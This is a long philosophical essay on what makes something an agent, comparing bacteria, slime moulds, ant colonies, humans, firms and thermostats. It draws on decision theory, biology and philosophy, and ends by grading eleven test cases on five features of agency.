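Whether the colony counts as an agent or a device can also depend on whether we consider computing time as well as description length. The rules for a single ant are short, so a mechanical description of the colony may be the shorter one. But using it would mean simulating thousands of ants, whereas "the colony will exploit the nearest food" gives a rough prediction immediately. Orseau and colleagues consider weights that penalise long calculations as well as long descriptions, which make the colony more likely to count as an agent. Computing time matters to anyone who has to predict what the ants will do before they do it, though it wouldn't matter to the perfect predictor in Nozick's objection.

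### Agency as a social status

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further than Dennett in moving agency out of the system. They argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in social life, rather than a property that an individual has in some quantity. The question is then how people come to treat something as an agent and hold it accountable. The grammar of some languages provides direct evidence, because it distinguishes the boy in "the boy threw the rock" from the boy in "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle are responding to claims that AI programs have "increasing agency", and they worry that such claims let companies shift blame onto their products.

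This is a plausible view of accountability, since people decide whom to hold responsible, and societies differ in how they decide. It is much less plausible for the behaviour that biologists study, because bacteria swam toward food for billions of years before anyone could attribute a status to them. Attributing agency to something also doesn't guarantee that the intentional stance will help predict its behaviour. If villagers blame a storm for deliberately ruining the harvest, they give it a social status, but they can't predict the next storm any better.

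## Humans and groups as the proposed central case

The simplest reason for making humans the central example of an agent is that the idea seems to be modeled on people. Children learn words like "try" and "on purpose" from what the people around them do, and later extend them to cats and robots. Villagers who blame a storm for ruining the harvest are also treating it like a person. And we would reject a theory that implied a woman baking bread wasn't an agent.

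People agree that humans are agents, but humans may not be a clear example of agency. People learned the word "star" from points of light in the night sky, and hardly anyone used to count the sun as a star, yet astronomers have learned a great deal about stars from it. The best example of an agent could likewise be something people don't ordinarily call an agent.

A better argument is that humans have more of the relevant abilities than anything else. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as seven capacities. An agent can represent its situation, have goals, estimate the value of each available action, choose between actions, plan and monitor itself, learn when results differ from what it expected, and do all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva has a few of these capacities. It swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle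 on a reef, but it can't plan. People have all seven, and they can also reason logically, make joint plans, reflect on themselves, regulate their behaviour by norms and change their ultimate goals.

Humans can also state their goals. An observer who sees a man hurrying toward a station can't tell whether he wants to catch a train or meet a friend, but she can ask him. With a bacterium, she has only its behaviour, which many different goals would fit equally well.

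However, the abilities that humans combine can be divided between different people or systems. To act effectively, an agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and some means of carrying out its plans. A route-finding app can plan a journey, but the driver chooses the destination. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which is whatever the patient would have wanted. Someone who studied only people acting for themselves might conclude that anything good at planning must have goals of its own. This is a reason not to study humans alone, but humans can still serve as the central case, because we recognise what the app lacks by knowing what a whole person would contribute.

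### Allais and the ideal agent

Humans are not expected utility maximisers. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that shows this. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, uses a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran in the 1970s:

| Choice | Option | Chance of $2,500 | Chance of $2,400 | Chance of nothing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
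| First | A | 33% | 66% | 1% | 18% |
| First | B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 82% |
| Second | C | 33% | 0 | 67% | 83% |
| Second | D | 0 | 34% | 66% | 17% |

Most people therefore chose B and C. Suppose that a utility function $U$ fits both choices, and set the utility of winning nothing to zero. Preferring B to A means that

$$U(2400)>0.33\,U(2500)+0.66\,U(2400)$$

which simplifies to $0.34\,U(2400)>0.33\,U(2500)$. Preferring C to D means that $0.33\,U(2500)>0.34\,U(2400)$. These can't both be true, whatever values we give to the two prizes. The first choice is the same as the second except that both options include an extra 66% chance of $2,400, and an expected utility maximiser ignores whatever two options have in common.

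One could reply that winning nothing feels worse for someone who has turned down a certain $2,400. If we count that as a separate outcome, a utility function fits the choices again. But if we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, the triviality problem returns.

The effect is also less general than its fame suggests. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) examine 81 experiments from 29 studies and call the finding fragile. It is most likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one (for example, $2,400 and $2,500).

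It is also not obvious that people who choose B and C are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. If the theory is wrong about risk, these choices don't show that people are irrational.

### Preferences that go round in circles

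A cycle would be more serious, because no utility function of any kind can represent it. If someone prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, then $U(a)$ would have to be greater than itself.

In 1969, Tversky tested for cycles in people's preferences using five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. In a version with 2007 prices, the first gamble offers a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $26.60, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles have such similar chances that a person might choose between them by the prize, and so prefer each gamble to the next. But when she compares the first with the last, the difference in chances is obvious, and she might prefer the last. Tversky concluded that some people have cyclic preferences.

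Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, think this conclusion mistakes a change of mind for a cycle. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her choices seem to form a cycle, but she has a consistent ranking on each day.

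To distinguish the two, Regenwetter and colleagues use an inequality that holds for anyone who has a consistent ranking at each moment, however often it changes:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)+P(B\text{ over }C)-P(A\text{ over }C)\le 1$$

The professor's total is $\tfrac23+\tfrac23-\tfrac13=1$, so she passes. A colleague chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His total is 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce his choices, even though they look more consistent than hers.

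Tversky had picked his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, and each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight broke at least one such inequality, but only one did so by more than chance would explain. They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles, and again only one student broke the inequalities significantly. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen violations, so it would probably have caught more cycles if they were common.

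This is good evidence that few people have cyclic preferences between gambles like these, but the question is still open. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments on a different kind of gamble, in which Butler and Pogrebna found cycles and attributed them to genuinely intransitive preferences. Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right, their result doesn't show that people are ideal agents, because their test lets a person's ranking change from one choice to the next for no reason, whereas an expected utility maximiser keeps the same utility function throughout.

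### How consistent people are

Consistency can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a shopper has $20. When apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, she buys 8 apples and 4 pears. When the prices are reversed, she buys 4 apples and 8 pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $16, so she has chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper. The contradiction disappears if we pretend that she had only $16, or 80% of her actual budget, so her consistency score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits all of a person's choices.

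*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used this measure in a large experiment. Silverman (2015), a co-author, reports scores for 1,182 people, with a median of 0.93 and a mean of 0.88. A quarter scored 0.998 or more, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less. Choi and colleagues also found that people whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, which suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

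Most people therefore come fairly close to maximising *some* utility function, which is a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. But a high score is not evidence of agency, since a machine that spent its whole budget on apples regardless of prices would score 1. Its choices would fit a utility function that counts apples.

### The slime mould and the third dish

Adding an unattractive option can change how slime moulds choose between two others, a departure from ideal rationality that shopkeepers exploit in humans. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) gave the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* a choice between dishes of oatmeal. Bright light damages the mould, so it has to weigh food against safety. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds went equally often to a dark dish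 with 3% oatmeal and a brightly lit one with 5%. Latty and Beekman then added a dark dish with 1% oatmeal. Few moulds went there, but about 80% now chose the 3% dish and about 20% the 5% dish.

The third dish didn't change the other two, so a mould that gave each dish a fixed value should have kept the same preference between them. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, point out that humans, bees, birds and individual ants shift their choices in the same way. They conclude that organisms tend to compare the available options with each other, and that this tendency doesn't depend on neurons.

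Such shifts needn't be defects. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, argues from mathematical models that an animal behaving optimally can change its preference when another option becomes available. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that even an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate transitivity, because the options it has now may indicate what food it will soon find. A second dark dish might similarly indicate that dark food is common nearby, which would make crossing into the light less worth the risk, but slime moulds may not respond to the dish for that reason.

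Something can depart from an ideal and still be a good example. Steam near its boiling point departs from the ideal gas law much more than helium does, but it is just as much a gas. A woman who saves for her retirement for thirty years is no less an agent because she once chose the second most expensive wine on a list only because a more expensive one was listed. Human inconsistency is a problem only if agents are defined as expected utility maximisers, and no physical system meets that definition.

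### Whether a person is one agent

Humans may still be a confusing example if each of them is really several agents. Some evidence for this comes from patients whose surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the side that only his left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene on the side that only his right hemisphere could see. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere controlled his speech but hadn't seen the snow, and when they asked him to explain his choices, he said that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

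This weakens the argument that humans can tell us their goals, because the patient seemed sincere but was wrong about why he chose the shovel. It doesn't clearly show that he was two agents. Outside such experiments, these patients mostly behave as one person. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two such patients could report where an object appeared anywhere in their field of view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of it. The operation seems to divide perception more thoroughly than action.

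Weakness of will puts an ordinary person's preferences at one time in conflict with their preferences at another. The psychiatrist George Ainslie attributed it to how people discount future rewards. Suppose a man values a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away at $A/(1+D)$. He can have a night out, a reward of size 5, or stay at home and get a reward of size 8 two days later. Ten days beforehand, he values the night out at 5/11, or 0.45, and the later reward at 8/13, or 0.62, so he plans to stay at home. On the night itself, he values them at 5 and 8/3, or 2.67, so he goes out. Ainslie treats the two preferences as rival interests that bargain with each other.

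Conflicting interests can also exist at the same time. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) models them as a committee in which every member has a veto. For example, one part of a woman might care only about pay and another only about free time, and she changes jobs only if neither part objects. She won't leave a relaxed job for a better-paid one with long hours, or the reverse. She isn't indifferent between the jobs, because a small pay rise in the demanding one still wouldn't make her leave the relaxed one. No single utility function describes her, but she never switches jobs in a cycle.

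These models explain a good deal of behaviour, but they don't show that the parts are better examples of agents than the person. The part that cares only about pay has no body and no boundary that anyone has found, and its perfectly consistent goal is an assumption of the model. The woman is the one who takes a job, and her case shows that an agent can pursue goals without having a single, settled set of them.

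### Firms and states

If a person can resemble a committee, some committees may also be agents. No single member of a firm needs all the abilities that a person combines, because the charter can set the goal, the directors can plan, and the employees can supply most of the knowledge and do the work. A state can also keep a treaty long after everyone who negotiated it has died.

Christian List and Philip Pettit defend group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as a system that has states representing its surroundings, has other states that motivate it, and can act on both. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A well-organised firm easily meets this definition. A crowd would too if we could determine its beliefs by counting how many members hold each one, but List and Pettit's main argument is that we can't.

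Suppose three directors are deciding whether to open a shop. They agree that they should open it if there is enough demand and they can afford it, and not otherwise.

| | Is there enough demand? | Can we afford it? | Should we open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

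The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same rule. The board can avoid contradiction by voting only on demand and cost and accepting what follows, but it will then open a shop that two of its three directors think it shouldn't open. List and Pettit conclude that a group that stays consistent over time must sometimes hold views that differ from the majority view of its members, which is why it makes sense to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

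Critics such as the philosopher Kirk Ludwig think that statements about what a group does are really about what its members do, each playing a part. The board's decision fits this reading well, since we can work out the result from each director's opinions and the voting rule without mentioning a group mind. List and Pettit agree that nothing exists in the firm beyond its members and their arrangements, but argue that nobody could keep track of all of these in a large organisation, so we have to treat the firm as an agent to predict it. That is Dennett's argument for the intentional stance. It shows that describing firms as agents is useful, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a useful description isn't enough for agency.

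A group can choose more consistently than its members. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that an inferior third option affects the choices of slime moulds, but that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants can be immune to this effect when choosing a nest. Beekman and Latty count individual ants among the animals whose choices it shifts.

Chai and Railton accept that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. This seems right, and it shows that an agent doesn't need a single body. But firms are poor candidates for the central example. Many people deny that they are agents, and since their members are already agents, it is hard to tell which features of agency belong to the firm itself and which come from its members.

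### Whether to start with amoebas

People who study agency also disagree about what to study first. Some argue that nobody can understand human agency before understanding the agency of an amoeba, and that the two differ only in degree. On this view, introspection makes humans seem easier to study but may mislead us, because it comes with feelings of free will and other products of evolution that may have nothing to do with agency, and because evolution had no need to make it accurate. An amoeba gives no introspective reports, and we can test ideas about it by experiment.

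The other side answers that amoebas have agency only in a deficient form, because they can't imagine what would have happened if they had acted otherwise, or draw logical conclusions. Someone who wants to understand how a computer adds doesn't have to begin with the clay tokens that accountants in ancient Mesopotamia used to count goods. She would learn more by counting things and practising sums, because the token system is full of details that have nothing to do with addition. Simple things can also be hard to understand. A short program written to add two numbers is easier to follow than the electrical states of a chip that does the same sum very efficiently.

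The study of agency doesn't have to start with amoebas. People understood a lot about heredity from pea plants before they knew much about the genetics of microbes, and psychologists have learned about human planning without studying single cells. Studying simple organisms also may not be enough, since even detailed knowledge of the chemistry *E. coli* uses to steer hasn't shown biologists how to describe it as an agent.

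But the comparison with clay tokens assumes that we already understand what agency is, which the amoeba side denies. We can dismiss the tokens as a clumsy form of addition because we have a clear theory of addition. We have no such theory of agency, so we don't know which details of an amoeba are irrelevant. Someone who had never heard of addition and had seen only a blinking circuit board might learn a great deal from the tokens. Putting three tokens with four is real addition, however primitive. If the comparison holds, amoebas have real agency in a simple form, which favours studying them.

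Slime moulds have already been useful in this way. They have no neurons, so Latty and Beekman could use them to test whether brains cause the effect of the third dish, which an experiment on humans alone couldn't do. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) draw on another slime mould experiment to suggest that very different organisms share fundamental principles of decision-making. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* is more cautious and asks whether organisms with and without neurons have arrived at similar ways of organising decisions.

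Neither amoebas nor humans are a suitable starting point for studying every feature of agency. Researchers can use an amoeba to study how a system compares options without a brain, but not how someone gives up one ambition for another. People can compare options and give up ambitions, but the second ability makes the first harder to isolate, because a participant may guess what an experiment is about and change her answer.

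## Ordering the cases between stones and people

People who disagree about whether to start with amoebas or humans mostly agree that an amoeba is more of an agent than a stone and less of one than a person. This suggests that agency comes in degrees, but the degrees needn't fall on a single scale. We can rank any two people by height, but not always by athletic ability, because a weightlifter may be stronger than a marathon runner but have less stamina. Both are still more athletic than someone with less strength and less stamina than either.

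### The size of a goal

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Michael Levin (2019) compares systems by how far away their goals can be in space and time. He plots time on one axis and distance on the other, with the system at the centre, and draws a boundary around all the events the system can measure and try to influence. He calls this region the system's *cognitive light cone*, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another.

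A tick has a very small light cone, because it senses only what is next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers far more and can anticipate a little, but Levin thinks nobody could make it care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. People remember most of a lifetime and plan decades ahead, and a few worry about the eventual death of the sun.

We can roughly place *E. coli* on the same diagram. Its receptors store information for several seconds, and its runs last about one second. It can swim at most 0.1 millimetres in five seconds. If we take one second as its future and 0.1 millimetres as its range, and read "several miles" as five kilometres, Levin's limits for the dog are about a million times larger in time and 50 million times larger in distance. Real dogs probably fall well short of these limits, but they would still far exceed the bacterium on both measures.

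The ordering depends on how far a system's goals extend, not on how far the system can travel. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes the two by giving each agent two light cones, one for the physical states it can reach and one for what it cares about. A bacterium in a traveller's gut can cross an ocean without its goals extending any further.

Levin also uses light cones to explain cancer. A healthy cell helps maintain an organ for decades, but a cancer cell has lost electrical contact with its neighbours and multiplies much as a single-celled organism would, so he says its light cone has shrunk to one cell. He predicts that changing the communication between cells can cause or prevent cancer. In the experiments he cites, changing the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles made normal pigment cells spread like a melanoma. The opposite change in voltage stopped human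 cancer genes from causing their usual tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signals help determine what cells build, but weaker evidence that the cells have goals that grow and shrink, because one can describe the same results in terms of signals and growth alone.

The main problem with using light cones to rank agents is that a system can pursue a large goal in a very simple way. A thermostat that controls the heating for a city district regulates a larger area than most dogs care about, but it is no more of an agent than a thermostat in a living room. Light cones can also differ in shape. If one animal remembers things for years but never leaves its pond, and another forgets within a day but roams a valley, neither has the larger light cone in every respect. Levin calls the measure semi-quantitative, says that the spectrum isn't simply linear, and acknowledges that finding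 out what a system's goals are takes difficult experiments.

### Five levels of living activity

Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, rank kinds of activity rather than the size of goals. They argue that all living things are agents, and distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the organism does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organismic | Keeps itself alive | A cell adjusts the fats in its membrane to keep it fluid |
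| 2. Ontogenetic | Grows and matures | A plant produces leaves, then flowers and fruit |
| 3. Directed | Responds to its surroundings in a way that is closely tied to a goal | A bacterium follows a gradient of food |
| 4. Directed, with extended flexibility | Chooses between routes to a goal and changes course if one fails | A lion hunts |
| 5. With a preconceived goal | Plans for something unconnected with its present situation | A person prepares for next winter |

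Rosslenbroich and colleagues place bacteria mainly at levels 1 and 3, with some growth at level 2 after a cell divides. They don't discuss dogs, but their reasoning about lions suggests that a dog belongs at level 4. A lion combines many kinds of behaviour to catch prey when it is hungry, but it doesn't plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow when it is well fed. They attribute food burying in squirrels to a fixed pattern of action, so a dog that buries a bone may not be planning ahead either.

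The order of the levels is less controversial than where they begin. Moreno doesn't count a cell's internal upkeep as agency, whereas Rosslenbroich and colleagues do. The psychologist Michael Tomasello starts his series of levels with reptiles, which appeared more than three billion years after the first cells. Rosslenbroich and colleagues expect gradual transitions between levels 3, 4 and 5, and accept that others might divide the levels differently.

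A more serious objection is that the levels count too much of what happens to an organism as agency. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it. Rosslenbroich and colleagues reply that the kitten is an agent because it likes the warmth and chooses to stay, at least if it is old enough to leave. They also say that a cat falling off a roof behaves as an agent, since it turns to land on its feet. The turn is plausibly something the cat does, but the fall isn't, and the levels don't distinguish the two.

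The levels also exclude everything that isn't alive. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent with a limited range of abilities if it can learn a map of a room and turn itself on when dust builds up. Such a robot does some of what an organism does at level 3, but it has no metabolism, so it doesn't reach level 1.

### Wholes and their parts

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, asks whether a whole is more of an agent than its parts, rather than where agency begins. The parts of a system often conflict, and he calls the unresolved conflicts *frustrations*. He counts a whole as more of an agent than its parts if its organisation resolves more frustrations than the parts could by each doing what is immediately best for itself.

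Suppose three cells can each be in state A or state B. Each cell would do better in B, but each pair of cells also needs to match. That makes six needs, three for individual cells and three for pairs:

| Cells in state B | Cells in their better state | Matching pairs | Needs met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If all three cells start in A, none will switch alone, because a cell that did would gain a better state but lose two matches. An organisation that makes them all switch, one after another, passes through a worse arrangement to reach the best one. Watson compares this to delayed gratification.

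Even a ball can do something similar, because its momentum may carry it over a small bump into a deeper valley. Watson therefore places it slightly above zero. But momentum contains information only about the ball's latest motion, while a more capable system can store detailed information about when a short-term loss will lead to a better result. Watson describes simulated networks that acquire such information without a teacher. A network settles into an arrangement, random changes disturb it, and it settles again. Each time it settles, it slightly strengthens the connections that favour that arrangement. Better arrangements tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the network settles into them more often and over time becomes better at finding them.

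By this standard, a dog is more of an agent than its cells. If a cell's goal is to survive and multiply, the trillions of cells in a dog do this together on dry land for years, which a loose colony couldn't. But the verdict depends on whether we consider the cells together or one at a time, because a skin cell that dies to protect the dog doesn't survive any better itself.

A bacterium is harder to place because its parts are molecules, and it is unclear what goals molecules would have. If their goal is to reach equilibrium, the bacterium works against that goal, because it stays alive by keeping them out of equilibrium. Watson accepts that the result depends on how we define the parts and their goals. More importantly for ranking, he compares each system only with its own parts, so we can't use his proposal to decide whether a dog is more of an agent than a bacterium.

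### Separate dimensions

Another scheme, which comes from work on the risks of advanced AI, gives up the single scale and lists six traits, each a matter of degree. A plausible placement of the bacterium and the dog is:

| Trait | What it involves | Bacterium | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | None | Some |
| Planning | Considering many courses of action, including long ones | None | A little |
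| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by their outcomes | None | Some |
| Scale | Being sensitive to distant or long-term effects | Almost none | Local |
| Coherence | Working as a whole toward the plan one judges best | Unclear, since it has no plans | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans when circumstances change | Very little | High |

The dog does better on every trait that clearly applies to both, but in other comparisons each agent can do better on different traits. A person plans much further ahead than a dog but may be less coherent, like the man who decides to stay at home and then goes out. Chai and Railton similarly represent each agent as a point in a space with seven dimensions, one for each of their capacities, and clusters of points might correspond to different kinds of agent.

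The main weakness of the six traits is that they are all features of a planner. They don't include self-maintenance, so a bacterium scores barely higher than a thermostat. Someone who thinks a cell is the central example of an agent would choose different traits, and nothing in the scheme shows which choice is right.

### How biologists grade natural selection

Evolutionary biology shows that a science can work with a graded category. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009), a philosopher of biology, defines a *Darwinian population* in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. He distinguishes three kinds of case:

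- *Minimal* cases meet three basic conditions. Their members vary, they pass on their variations, and some reproduce more than others as a result.
- *Paradigm* cases also have features that allow selection to produce complex adaptations. Inheritance is very reliable, for example, and success depends on what the members are like rather than on luck.
- *Marginal* cases only roughly meet the basic conditions.

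The cells in a human body vary, pass on features when they divide, and multiply at different rates. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain's conclusion that these cells meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but aren't a paradigm case of it. Biologists can then ask how much of a tumour's growth natural selection explains without first deciding whether the tumour "really" evolves.

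Researchers who treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree still disagree about what makes a case a paradigm. John Matthewson (2015), in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, agrees with Godfrey-Smith that competition over reproduction is essential, but argues that Godfrey-Smith's account leaves out another factor, which he describes by adapting the existing idea of exchangeability. Grading cases is also compatible with setting a minimum requirement. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* considers whether the whole biosphere could evolve by natural selection although it is a single lineage. It notes that some researchers grade cases, but proposes a firm requirement that selection explain facts about a population and not just changes in one individual.

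Biologists can grade populations usefully because they know what happens when a feature is weak. If inheritance is unreliable, for instance, improvements disappear before they can accumulate. Agency researchers have a few comparable results, such as Richens and colleagues' proof that competence at long sequences of goals requires a world model. But nobody has shown in general what a system loses if it has feedback without self-maintenance, or self-maintenance without feedback.

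### The test cases compared

We can apply the same approach to the eleven test cases. The table below grades them on the five features that definitions of agency rely on:

- **Boundary:** is it clear where the system ends?
- **Feedback:** does part of it register an error and help correct it?
- **Self-maintenance:** does it keep up the conditions of its own existence?
- **Source of action:** does it control its exchanges with its surroundings, and change how it does so if its actions start to have different effects?
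- **World model:** does it store information about its surroundings and use it to predict what will happen?

| System | Boundary | Feedback | Self-maintenance | Source of action | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | No: no part registers its position | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Partly: gases flow through it | No: it just grows or shrinks with its supply | Partly: it draws up wax but can't replace it | No | No |
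| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: it controls the heater but never changes its rule | No: it predicts nothing |
| Virus | Partly: its edge is unclear inside a cell | No | Partly: it spreads, but a host has to copy it | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: it controls its swimming but has fixed reflexes | Partly: it stores recent concentrations |
| Slime mould | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: it can learn to cross salty bridges | Partly: it stores salt as a kind of memory |
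| Ant colony | Partly: its trails could be inside or outside | Yes | Yes | Partly: it finds new routes by fixed rules | Partly: its trails record where food is |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: it remembers other ways in |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm | Partly: contractors could be inside or outside | Yes | Partly: it replaces staff, who maintain themselves | Yes | Yes: its members do the modelling |

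The flame and the thermostat show why no single order fits all five features. The flame partly maintains itself and the thermostat corrects errors, but neither does both. Whether one is more of an agent than the other depends on which feature matters more, and we can't determine that from the features themselves.

Many other pairs are easier to rank. We can rank one system above another without weighing the features if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The bacterium therefore outranks the thermostat, and the cat outranks the bacterium. Of the 55 pairs, we can rank 36, and another four are ties. The remaining 15 have no order, but ten of these are unranked only because of the boundary column. For example, we can't rank the ant colony above the stone because the stone has a clearer edge, but that is hardly a reason to think the stone might be more of an agent.

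If we leave out the boundary, only five pairs remain unranked: the thermostat with the flame or the virus, and the firm with the bacterium, the slime mould or the ant colony. The firm models its surroundings better than those three do and can change its own policies, but it depends on its members, who are already agents, to do most of what keeps it going.

Grading the features more finely would make some of the agreed rankings less secure. The table records whether a system uses feedback, but not how well it does so. A thermostat can hold a room within a degree of its setting, while *E. coli* climbs a shallow gradient at a small fraction of its swimming speed. If we graded feedback by accuracy, the thermostat might do better on that feature, and the bacterium would then no longer outrank it on every feature.

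Levin's later paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls simple homeostatic circuits, the kind a thermostat has, an ideal candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This is reasonable for studying feedback, since a thermostat has little else to complicate it, but less so for studying agency as a whole, because a thermostat clearly has only a boundary and feedback. The same paper holds that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics, which would place everything, even a stone, above zero on the scale.

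The cat and the human are the only test cases that score "yes" on all five features, though a dog would too. Levin's light cones and the five levels both put the human higher, but a cat is about as good an example of the five features together, and it has no language or career plans to distract us from them. It is still far too complicated for anyone to trace how its parts produce all five, although biologists can trace how *E. coli* steers.

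## Whether agency is one thing with sharp edges

Cats and people have all five features and a stone has only one, so there are clear cases at both ends. That leaves open what kind of category "agent" is, and there are four main possibilities.

Agency could be one thing with sharp edges, though nobody has found its defining feature yet. Gold was once like this. For thousands of years people recognised it by its colour, weight and resistance to most acids, and fakes sometimes fooled them. We now know that an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. Or agency could be one thing with vague edges, like heat. Temperature is a single quantity, but no exact temperature separates a warm bath from a hot one.

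"Agent" could also be a cluster concept, like "game". Most games have rules, opponents and a way to win, but patience has no opponent and leapfrog usually has no winner. Or the word could cover several different things, as "jade" does. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that jade was two minerals with different compositions, now called jadeite and nephrite.

A vague category can have excellent examples. "Hot" is vague, but boiling water is clearly hot. But if "agent" is like "jade", which names two different minerals, a cell and a person could be central examples of different things, and the question of which is the better example of an agent would have no answer.

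### Evidence for each possibility

If agency is a sharp kind, one condition should explain its other features and settle the hard cases. Gold's number of protons helps explain why it is heavy and resists acid, and determines whether any lump of yellow metal is gold. Nobody has found a condition that does this for agency. If agency is a single kind with vague edges, there should be one underlying quantity, and people should mostly agree about which systems have more of it. The flame and the thermostat count against this, because each has a feature of agency that the other lacks.

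If "agent" names a cluster of features, and isn't just a word that different systems share, those features should occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose researchers scored 320 systems on five features, each present in half of the systems. If the features were independent, about 10 systems would have all five and about 10 would have none. If 120 had all five and another 120 had none, the features would clearly tend to occur together, and we would want to know why.

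Six of the eleven test cases have all five features at least in part, but this is weak evidence that the features cluster, because the eleven aren't a random sample and five of the six are organisms or groups of organisms that share a common ancestor. Natural selection also gives a reason for the features to occur together in living things, since an organism that maintains itself usually does better if it can also steer toward food. Engineers have no such reason to combine them and can build a thermostat that has feedback but doesn't maintain itself. "Agent" may therefore be a good cluster concept for organisms but not for machines.

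A continuous scale can also contain a natural dividing line. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, one commenter argues that the separation between agents and their surroundings comes from how we describe the world. Another replies that the bonds within a chair are much stronger than the bonds between the chair and the floor, so a chart of bond strengths would show a gap no matter who drew it. If most systems were near one end or the other of a scale of agency, the gap between them would be a reasonable place to divide agents from non-agents.

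### Moving triangles and odd numbers

Our intuitions about which things are agents can't settle the matter. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from each other.

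James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, two critics of the idea that all organisms are agents, adapted the film by replacing the shapes with a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to show how easily people see intentions that aren't there. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball objects that the students weren't so wrong, because Heider and Simmel had planned the movements to suggest a story. There were agents behind the movements, though not inside the triangles. Ball adds that if simple particles moved like this without an animator, we would surely find sensors and feedback inside them.

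He is right about the film, but the phage is a bad example. He describes its pursuit of a bacterium as a simpler version of a fox's pursuit of a hare, with feedback between sensing and movement, but phages can't propel themselves. They drift until they bump into a cell. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) describes a better example, a film from the late 1950s in which a human immune cell crawls after a zigzagging bacterium and engulfs it, presumably by following a chemical trail. A viewer would see a chase in both films and would need to know about the mechanisms to tell which one was real.

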